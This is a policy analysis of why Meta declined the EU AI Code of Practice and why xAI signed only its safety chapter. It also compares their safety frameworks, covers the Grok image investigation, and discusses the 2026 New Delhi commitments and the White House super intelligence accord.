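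Much of the pressure also comes from the Act, which European lawmakers adopted in 2024 and applies to European and Chinese providers as well. An American company selling a general-purpose model in the EU would have to document it and respect copyright law even without the Code. The administration may have good objections to those duties, but the Act imposes them, and no company could have avoided them by refusing to sign the Code.

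## Why Meta declined the EU Code

Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU Code because the text created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The second complaint is partly right, but the first is weaker, since a developer outside the Code has even less idea what the AI Office will accept. Google had similar worries and signed anyway, so Meta's stated reasons are probably not the whole explanation. The copyright chapter may have mattered, although Meta could have signed only the other chapters. So far, refusing seems to have had few consequences for Meta.

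### Kaplan's statement

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign it. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes him as saying that the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties" and measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that this "over-reach" would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them.

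Kaplan also claimed support from European business. According to the financial news site TipRanks, he cited a letter in which 44 large companies, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and Airbus, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". But a company can want the Act delayed and still sign the Code, as Mistral did. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral was among the European AI companies that had asked for a two-year delay, which the Commission had refused.

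Kaplan didn't name any of the provisions he objected to, so we have to compare the Code with the Act to see which ones fit his description.

### Does the Code go beyond the AI Act?

In several places it does. The copyright measures in the table come from a law firm's guide, UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | Technical documents for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model | A standard form, and normally 14 days to answer those companies |
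| Copyright, Article 53(1)(c) | A policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs | Steps to prevent infringing outputs, a contact point and a complaints service |
| Testing, Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluation of the model, including adversarial testing | Free access for independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed |
| Systemic risk, Article 55(1)(b) | Assessment and mitigation | Measurable risk tiers, and a promise to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
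| Serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | Reports "without undue delay" | Fixed deadlines, some as short as two days |

The Code's additions on documentation and incidents mostly fill in details the Act leaves open, such as how long an "undue delay" is. The Act itself calls for codes of practice to settle questions like that.

Meta's best example of the Code going beyond the Act would be outside testing. Article 55 doesn't require it, and the Act's preamble mentions independent testing only as one option. A developer could therefore argue that thorough testing by its own staff satisfies the law, whereas a signatory usually has to allow outside testing. The case is less clear for the copyright chapter. The Act doesn't mention complaints or infringing outputs, but a copyright policy that ignored what the model produces would be obviously incomplete.

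So Kaplan was right that the Code contains measures the Act doesn't spell out, but "far beyond" is an exaggeration for most of them.

The Commission's main reply is that the Code is voluntary and that the Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board have found it "adequate" for demonstrating compliance. This doesn't really answer Kaplan, because a code is adequate if following it is enough to satisfy the Act, even if it requires twice as much as the law does.

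Refusing to sign doesn't free a company from the extra measures either, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis. But a company that hasn't signed can argue that the law doesn't require a particular measure, while a signatory has already agreed to it. That is a sensible reason not to sign for a company that expects to disagree with the AI Office.

### Legal uncertainty

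When Kaplan made his statement, member states and the AI Office had yet to approve the Code, and the Commission published further guidance on the rules for general-purpose models that same day, according to Kroet. A cautious legal department could reasonably have waited a few weeks, and Meta could have done so without refusing because the Commission set no final deadline for signing. Meta still hadn't signed more than a year after the Commission approved the text.

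A second, longer-lasting uncertainty is whether following the Code is enough to comply with the Act. Under the Act, a developer that follows official European standards gets a legal presumption of compliance, while one that follows a code of practice may only "rely on" it to demonstrate compliance. UGGC Avocats overstates the benefit of signing by describing it as a presumption of compliance. A signatory could do everything in the Code and still be found non-compliant by the AI Office or a court. Some points are also unsettled, including when a company may use a marginal-risk clause.

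The European Commission replies that signing gives more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. This is persuasive, and it suggests that Meta chose the worse option if it mainly wanted legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has to work out what would count as "adequate means" of compliance, which is a vaguer question than how the AI Office will interpret "acceptable" risk, which signatories may still face.

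### Other possible reasons

Several other explanations are plausible, but the evidence for all of them is circumstantial.

The copyright chapter would have limited how Meta collects training data, and Meta seems keen to avoid such limits. In 2026 it proposed commercial terms that let it use "any content" from websites linked to companies' Facebook and Instagram accounts, for purposes that included training. Infobae's *Cuál es la fecha en la que Meta iniciará a usar el* (2026) reports that Meta removed the word "train" after publishers objected and limited its use of the content to advertising and commercial products. Meta said website owners could still state their preferences in a robots.txt file, but Nieman Lab, which Infobae cites, pointed out that the revised terms did not expressly promise to obey the file. Signatories of the copyright chapter make that promise. TradingPedia's *Meta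 Delays Rollout of Planned Commercial Terms Revision* (2026) reports that Meta paused the changes on 6 November.

This dispute came more than a year after Meta refused to sign, so it shows only that Meta still wants plenty of freedom in how it uses web content. The copyright chapter also can't explain why Meta rejected the whole Code, since Meta could have signed without accepting that chapter, as xAI did.

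Lawsuits over training data may have added to Meta's worry. American authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books, and French publishers sued it in Paris in March 2025. Its lawyers may not have wanted it to promise publicly, during such cases, to collect only lawfully accessible content. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three chapters while authors were suing them too.

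Meta's practice of releasing open-weight models seems a weaker explanation for its refusal now than it did in 2025, when the company was best known for Llama. A signatory may have to restrict or withdraw a model whose risks become unacceptable, which is very hard once other people have copied the weights. But Mistral signed the Code, and it releases many open-weight models. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, also signed, although it may have no systemic-risk model, in which case signing committed it to less.

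Meta has since withheld the weights of its strongest models, but it has not changed its position on the Code. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the first Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed. Meta still releases some smaller models openly, so its objection still applies, but to fewer of its models.

There is no public evidence that US officials encouraged Meta to refuse before it announced its decision. Bertuzzi reported the US administration's complaint about forced signatures two weeks after the announcement. Support from Washington could have made refusing feel safer, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had the same government's support and signed.

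The last explanation is that Meta was fed up with EU regulators, but Google had similar grounds for frustration and still agreed to sign. The Commission had fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and Kaplan's remark that Europe was on "the wrong path" sounds like a complaint about more than one document. Google has paid far larger EU fines and made nearly the same criticism. When it agreed to sign, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the AI Act and the Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI", according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

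I can only guess that Meta cared more than Google did about being free to argue with the AI Office over individual measures. That would explain why it turned down all three chapters, including the ones that would have been little burden.

### Meta's own safety framework

Meta accepts several other safety commitments. It signed the White House commitments in 2023, the Seoul commitments in 2024 and the White House accord of September 2026, and it helps fund and run the Frontier Model Forum. It also met the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework.

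That first version, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new version is an improvement in that it adds a third area of catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model. But it may be a step back on stopping work, since the Future of Life Institute lists Meta among the developers that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

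Meta applies the framework to its models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found that the first Muse Spark's remaining risks were acceptable for use in the Meta AI assistant. On 9 July 2026, Meta (2026) reported that version 1.1 had reached the "high risk" threshold before the company added safeguards, though not for loss of control. After adding and testing the safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in every area and released the model.

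Meta's own process is close to the one in the Code's safety chapter, so Meta probably didn't decline because it was unwilling to test models or write reports. The larger difference is who checks the work. Meta wrote the thresholds, ran the process and decided its safeguards were good enough. A signatory makes the same decisions, but it has promised to send the AI Office an unredacted framework and a report before release.

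### The labelling code

In July 2026 Meta signed another voluntary EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers marking and labelling material such as deepfakes. The Commission's first list, published at the start of August, had more than 180 signatories. According to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*, Google had joined a few days before Meta.

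Like the general-purpose Code, it gives companies a way to show they meet binding duties in the AI Act, in this case under Article 50, according to Help Net Security. Meta therefore can't object in principle to voluntary EU codes backed by binding law.

Meta also had reservations about the transparency code it agreed to sign. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of public policy for Europe, warned that too many different labels could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers. He also acknowledged that the technical standards were still changing. So Meta accepted some legal and technical uncertainty in 2026, after citing uncertainty as a reason to refuse the earlier code in 2025.

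The most likely difference is how much each code required Meta to change. Reinisch noted that Meta announced its approach to labelling AI-generated content in February 2024 and already works with other companies on standards for it. Signing the labelling code committed Meta largely to a policy it already had. The general-purpose Code would have given it new obligations to a regulator and to copyright holders.

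### What refusing has cost

Meta has not disclosed whether it has done the gap analysis that the Commission suggests. Outsiders can see its safety reports and its summaries of training content.

Meta released Muse Spark in the EU without signing the Code. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the model's EU market date as 8 April 2026, the same day Meta launched it. In that document, Meta answered "No" when asked whether it had signed the Code. When asked how it had respected copyright holders' opt-outs, it linked to a page about its web crawlers.

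The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries for transparency and usefulness. The table combines Meta's dates with the grades from a 2 December 2026 copy of AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Model | On the EU market | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | C | D+ |
| Muse Image | 7 July 2026 | C | D+ |
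| Muse Glimmer (open weights) | Date not given | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Unclear | No entry | No entry |
| Muse Wonder | Unclear | No entry | No entry |

AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) explains the model's mediocre grades. Meta put some key information on other web pages, and its account of crawled data scored only 24% for usefulness. But signatories to the Code do little better. Claude Opus 5 has the same grades as Muse Spark, and GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+.

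AIAL also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none that it could find. All of them come from companies that signed the Code, and none from Meta. This may only reflect where the researchers looked, not worse compliance by signatories. The list omits Alibaba and Zhipu, which have no summaries on the page even though people in the EU can download their models.

The entries for Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder may be missing because Meta hasn't released the models in the EU, because it hasn't published summaries, or because AIAL hasn't found them. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not decided in October whether to publish Muse Wonder's weights. Even a genuinely open licence would probably not reduce Meta's documentation duties, because a model that Meta describes as equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic is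 likely to carry systemic risk.

We don't know whether Meta received one of the Commission's information requests in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Meta had updated its Muse Spark summary in July, so it was a less obvious target for a copyright request. A safety request seems more plausible, because Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, links the requests to hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. But cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* does not mention Meta.

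Meta has no seat on the taskforce, and if it did receive a request, it had fewer answers prepared than a signatory. These disadvantages are real but small relative to its revenue, and no fine or restriction on a Muse model has followed. Meta was still not on the Commission's list of signatories on 9 September 2026, and it has announced no change of position since.

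## Why xAI signed one chapter of the EU Code

xAI signed the Code's safety and security chapter and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. It gave only brief reasons in July 2025, but its later behaviour suggests that it really does object to disclosing its training data. The signature still stood in September 2026, after xAI had combined with SpaceX. Its record on the chapter it signed is mixed. xAI publishes a safety framework and test results, but the framework doesn't say how dangerous a model would have to be for the company to hold it back.

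### The announcement

xAI announced its decision on X on 31 July 2025, two days before the AI Act's duties began to apply to new models. According to Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it "supports AI safety" and that one portion of the Act and the Code promotes it. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly (an) over-reach".

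Like Meta, xAI didn't name the provisions it disliked. Its complaint about copyright is fairly easy to understand, since signatories accept limits on what their crawlers may collect. Its objection to the transparency chapter is harder to understand, because the Act requires most of that chapter's documentation anyway, and signatories can keep the documentation form confidential.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to give up trade secrets and compels speech. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the suit and calls the law "modest on its face". A company that fights such a law in court would probably also dislike reporting its data sources on a European form, even if only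 regulators and customers see the answers.

xAI may also have wanted some good publicity on safety. Two weeks before the announcement, Nolan (2025) reported that it had released Grok 4 without a system card, which is another name for a model card. xAI said that it had tested the model internally but gave no details. Nothing public shows that this criticism influenced the decision to sign.

### What xAI must still prove

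Signing one chapter changes only how xAI can show that it meets its legal duties.

| Duty in the AI Act | How xAI can show compliance | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security, Article 55 | By following the chapter it signed | A safety framework and system cards |
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | By its own means | Little, since the documents go to the AI Office and business customers |
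| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | By its own means | A short answer about opt-outs in its training-data summary |
| Training-data summary, Article 53(1)(d) | By publishing it, as full signatories must | Summaries for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 |

If the AI Office asks about copyright, xAI has to explain why its own policy satisfies the Act. The European Commission calls this demonstrating compliance "via alternative adequate means".

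Those means could be quite similar to the Code. For example, xAI could fill in the Code's documentation form without signing the transparency chapter. It could also write a copyright policy that names the opt-out signals its crawlers obey and tells rights holders where to complain. If xAI left out the promises it considers excessive, it would have to defend the omissions.

The best public evidence of xAI's approach is its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 8 July, six days before the model reached the EU market. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* identifies it as the company's first such summary. xAI reports training on more than 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of text and more than a billion images. It says it used every kind of source in the Commission's template, including licensed data, crawled websites and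 users' conversations with Grok.

The summary contains much less detail about individual sources. In the template's entry for large public datasets, xAI says that the data came from publicly available sources on the internet. In the entry for the most relevant domain names, it instead lists types of website, such as patent databases and "community sites". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says that the duty to publish a summary is partly meant to help people exercise their copyright and personal data rights. A newspaper couldn't tell from xAI's answers whether the company had trained Grok on its articles.

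xAI is just as brief about copyright opt-outs. It states that it "respects opt-out signals" and gives one example, which is that it doesn't train on X data from users who have opted out. It doesn't mention robots.txt or say how the owner of an ordinary website can refuse. This was an obvious place to describe its alternative to the copyright chapter. xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller policy, but rights holders can't judge that from the summary.

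The summary may also have been late. xAI's system card for an earlier model, Grok 4.20, is dated 7 April 2026. If xAI released Grok 4.20 in the EU as a new model, it should have published a training summary for that model too. xAI would have until August 2027 to comply if Grok 4.20 counted as an update to a model already on the market before August 2025.

### Which safety documents xAI has produced

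The chapter requires two main documents, a safety framework and a model report. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report must include test results and at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. A signatory normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

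These reports aren't public, so we can't tell whether xAI has sent them. xAI does publish system cards. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) refers to Grok 4's card, so that card existed by 26 August 2025. Grok 4 initially had no card, but this did not breach the Code because xAI released the model before signing.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is closer to what the chapter asks for. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are also the four main risks in xAI's current framework. A card like this could serve as the public summary of a model report, although the full report would have to justify the decision to release the model in more detail.

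The framework has changed more. In the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's law on frontier AI. The next version, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026 and cites the EU chapter for its terminology and choice of risks. Many of its passages on risk analysis also follow the chapter's wording closely. The table compares this newer version with what a framework should contain under the chapter.

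| What the chapter asks for | xAI's framework of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers, including one the model hasn't reached | Refers to "risk tiers" but doesn't define any |
| The safeguards needed at each tier | Lists safeguards such as refusals and filters, without linking them to tiers |
| Forecasts of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | None |
| A rule for going ahead | xAI will proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable |
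| Whether and how outsiders influence that decision | No description |
| Who is responsible for managing risks | Promises "risk owners" but doesn't say who they are |
| A list of changes with each update | None |

xAI's rule for going ahead is a real commitment, and almost identical to the Code's. But without the tiers, outsiders can't predict what xAI would do with a particular test result. xAI's list of possible responses to an unacceptable risk includes limiting features to trusted users and repeating the assessment, but it omits withdrawing the model, which the chapter includes. xAI mentions a temporary shutdown only in its section on incidents.

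xAI has a possible defence. Signatories need to publish only a summary, so the AI Office may have a version with proper tiers. xAI doesn't describe the published document as a summary, though, and it's hard to see why every tier would be too sensitive to publish.

The Future of Life Institute had already found similar problems in an earlier xAI framework, whose thresholds it criticized as non-binding. Its review ended before the current framework took effect. The new rule for going ahead partly addresses the complaint by connecting risk assessment to release. But because the tiers are missing, xAI can still decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the results, which is the institute's main worry.

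### The Grok image investigation

On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. X users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, and reports that X didn't restrict the feature until 8 January. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) adds that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

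The Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*. It then opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January, as the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced. X belongs to the same group as xAI, but the investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, rather than the AI Act. Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but the Digital Services Act applies it to the effects of a very large platform rather than those of a model.

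The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform and sent the required risk report beforehand, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for other breaches, including misleading verification badges. Vergnolle still treated the Grok case as undecided on 3 December 2026. Her study found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and that one called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

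This investigation can't establish whether xAI broke the Code, but the events are relevant to the chapter it signed. The chapter names child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the examples that signatories should draw on when they list possible risks. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. xAI could argue that much weaker tools can already undress people in photographs, or that the chapter doesn't apply if a separate, less capable image model made the pictures. So the chapter probably required xAI to consider this risk when assessing any model it covers, but not necessarily to treat the risk as systemic.

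The reporting commitment is more awkward for xAI. Signatories promise to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning that their model contributed to serious harm to someone's mental health or to certain breaches of fundamental rights. X restricted the feature on 8 January, so xAI presumably knew about the problem by then. If the chapter covered the model involved, an initial report was due by 23 January at the latest. xAI may have sent one, but such reports are confidential.

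The chapter also requires a company to give the people who manage systemic risk enough resources. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If that is accurate, it's hard to believe xAI could properly carry out the chapter's ten commitments on testing, security and reporting. The figure may exclude people elsewhere in the company who did some of this work.

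xAI's documents from the following summer show little sign that it learned from the episode. The framework of June 2026 doesn't mention child abuse material or intimate images, although it allows for risks beyond its four main ones. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* complained that the Grok training summary said nothing about removing child abuse material or any relevant measures. This is slightly harsh, since xAI did describe filters and classifiers for illegal content in general. But after such a scandal it had good reason to be more specific.

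The Commission's choice of law is weak evidence of whether xAI kept to the chapter. In January 2026 the Commission could already investigate X as a platform, but it couldn't yet enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Help Net Security reports that, since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. The ban applies to xAI whichever chapters it has signed.

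### After the combination with SpaceX

xAI's combination with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, doesn't seem to have affected the signature. The Commission's list of 9 September 2026 still had xAI under its old name, with the same note about one chapter as in April.

The provider's name changed that summer, from xAI LLC in the Grok 4.5 summary of 8 July to SpacexAI LLC in the version updated for Grok 4.6, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated 12 August. Both versions give the same address in Palo Alto and the same authorised representative in Estonia, so this looks like the same company under a new name. If so, its promises to the AI Office should continue. If a different legal entity had taken over the models, the Commission might reasonably ask it to sign again.

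### Two readings of the signature

On a favourable reading, xAI accepted the part of the Code that deals with severe risks and rejected rules it considered irrelevant to safety. This fits what the company said and Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. The chapter it signed also contains most of the Code's commitments and gives a foreign regulator access to unredacted safety documents. If xAI had only wanted to look cooperative, it could have signed the much lighter transparency chapter instead.

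The less favourable reading is that xAI took credit for signing while avoiding the terms most likely to constrain it. Article 55 already required it to manage systemic risks, and the chapter it signed lets each company set its own limits. The copyright chapter would have restricted its supply of data, and website owners can check their own records to see whether a crawler obeys robots.txt. xAI got some of the credit immediately. Bertuzzi opened his report on the first list by naming it alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as having "signed on", without mentioning that it had accepted only one chapter.

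Both motives could easily have played a part. xAI's stated objections are believable, especially given the California lawsuit, but its conduct since then gives only limited support to the favourable reading. Eleven months after announcing that it would sign, xAI adopted a framework built around the EU chapter, about a month before the Commission gained the power to issue fines. That timing suggests that approaching enforcement prompted the framework more than the signature did. If the AI Office turns out to have a fuller framework with clear risk tiers, xAI will deserve more credit than its public documents justify.

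## The New Delhi and White House pledges of 2026

Governments collected two new pledges from AI developers in 2026. The first, organised by India in February, contains almost nothing on severe risk. The second, a White House accord of 29 September, includes provisions for outside audits and board oversight but has no legal force. Meta signed both, and xAI signed the second. Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted the accord, so Meta's signature on it is weak evidence of what the company would accept from anyone else. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the EU Code in full, did not sign the accord.

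### The New Delhi commitments

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit, which followed the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes two commitments. Under the first, companies help produce evidence for policymakers on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, using data on how different sectors deploy it. Under the second, they work with governments on datasets and benchmarks for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultures. Each company may choose its own tools and evaluation methods.

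Neither of the two New Delhi commitments requires a developer to test for dangerous abilities, protect its weights or hold back a model, so the heading "A pair of safety commitments" in Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) overstates them. Multilingual testing could help safety a little, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Hindi. But India's technology ministry described the aim as better performance for "diverse populations", and a company could keep both promises while ignoring severe risks.

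India's priorities as host explain much of this. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces how the summits moved from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park to adoption and development in New Delhi. Vaishnaw told the summit that India wanted to "democratise" AI and deploy it at scale. He also spoke of finding collective solutions to risks, but the company pledges contain hardly any such solutions.

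The Indian government doesn't seem to have published a full list of signatories. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that Vaishnaw named some of the Indian companies and referred to the others as "leading frontier AI companies". The fullest list comes from a consultancy, in The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, and has 11 names:

- seven international developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
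- four Indian ones: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket

TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists nine of the same names but omits Amazon and Cohere. The Asia Group introduces its list with "including", so there may be other signatories.

Meta is on both lists, while xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and all Chinese developers are on neither. We don't know which companies India approached, so we should call these absent rather than hold-outs. India may not have been keen to court Chinese companies, because on the sidelines of the same summit it joined Pax Silica, a US-led technology alliance that Fortune describes as an effort to counter Chinese AI. xAI may have been an awkward guest because the scandal over Grok's sexualised images was only weeks old, but this is speculation.

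All six members of the Frontier Model Forum appear on The Asia Group's list. This isn't surprising, since the pledge required so little and India is a huge market. But it shows that Meta will sign a foreign government's text if the terms suit it.

### The terms of the White House accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump ordered the US government that same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, so the accord covers today's frontier models despite its title. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text, which calls for four layers of control at each company. The accord had no dates, and those in the table come from a meeting on 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes.

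| Layer | What the company promises | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
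| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the safeguards work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the process and receive the auditors' reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the companies promise to carry them out either way.

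The accord is stricter than the Seoul commitments in one respect. It requires signatories to have an outside auditor or evaluator, while Seoul signatories consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". But the reported terms don't set a threshold for severe risk or require a company to stop work on a model. If an auditor found that a safeguard didn't work, the company would have to deal with the problem but could apparently keep training and selling the model in the meantime.

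The accord differs more from the EU Code. Code signatories send their safety frameworks and model reports to a regulator, whereas under the accord the reports go to the company's own directors. The reported terms also leave out copyright rules, which xAI had explicitly objected to.

### Who wrote it and who signed

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started thinking about the accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about principles that the big developers could accept, and sent round a draft before the lunch. Huang helped gather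 support.

This account rests on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of them added that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

The table compares the accord with the New Delhi commitments for the twelve developers most relevant here.

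| Developer | New Delhi, February 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Attended the lunch but did not sign |
| Nvidia, xAI | Not on either list | Signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Zhipu | Not on either list | Did not sign |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch, so the White House had invited them. They may well have seen the draft, but nothing public shows whether anybody asked them to sign or why they didn't. Bezos may have been the wrong person to commit Amazon because he is no longer its chief executive, but that reason doesn't apply to Nadella. On this evidence, Microsoft is probably a hold-out from the accord, and Amazon may be one.

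Both companies signed the EU Code in full, so they don't avoid safety pledges in general. A lack of relevant models can't explain their absence either, since both train their own, and Nvidia signed despite being mainly a chip-maker.

No other company seems to have joined since. When the White House named the companies at the December meeting, it listed the same six, with xAI under the name SpaceX.

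### What had happened by December

On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Five days later he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force had formally adopted a charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

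The December meeting, held nine weeks after the signing, set the first deadlines and gave the companies four weeks to form a team and hire an auditor. This is less demanding for a developer that already pays outsiders to test its models, because it could perhaps extend an existing contract. The White House used softer language for the board committees, which the companies will only "aim" to convene by the end of January.

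By early December, the accord had led to a task force and a timetable, but there was no public sign that any of the six had hired an auditor because of it. It would be unfair to call this a failure before the deadline.

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty under the accord for missing the deadline. The FTC's role makes this slightly less certain, because the agency can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned might get into legal trouble. But the penalty would be for the false claim, and the accord would still not oblige anyone to commission an audit.

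### Criticism and defence

Journalists mostly criticised the accord for being vague. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* called it "thin on details", NDTV noted that it explained little about the checks and audits, and Stan pointed to its lack of penalties or a timeline. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interpreted the accord as a US decision to stick to self-regulation.

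The December dates partly address the complaint about timing, but leave open what an auditor must examine and how independent of the company it must be. The reported terms also don't require a company to publish the results. By January we may know that Meta has an auditor but not whether the auditor found anything wrong, and outsiders would have to rely on the company's own account.

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. This is a reasonable defence of a one-page text that competitors agreed on within about a week, since some of them would probably not have agreed to a longer one. The companies could also add the missing detail through shared standards if they do meet regularly.

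Trump's defence was weaker. When a reporter asked why the rules weren't tougher, he replied that the AI chief executives "love" America. Even if they do, they compete with each other, and a careful audit could delay a release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for government guardrails, so their companies' signatures don't show that they thought the accord was enough.

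### Why Meta and xAI signed

Meta and xAI had both complained that the EU Code over-reached, yet both accepted the accord, which included audits and board committees that no federal law required. This shows that Meta does not object in principle to promising more than the law requires. There are at least four plausible explanations for why the two companies accepted the accord after criticizing the Code.

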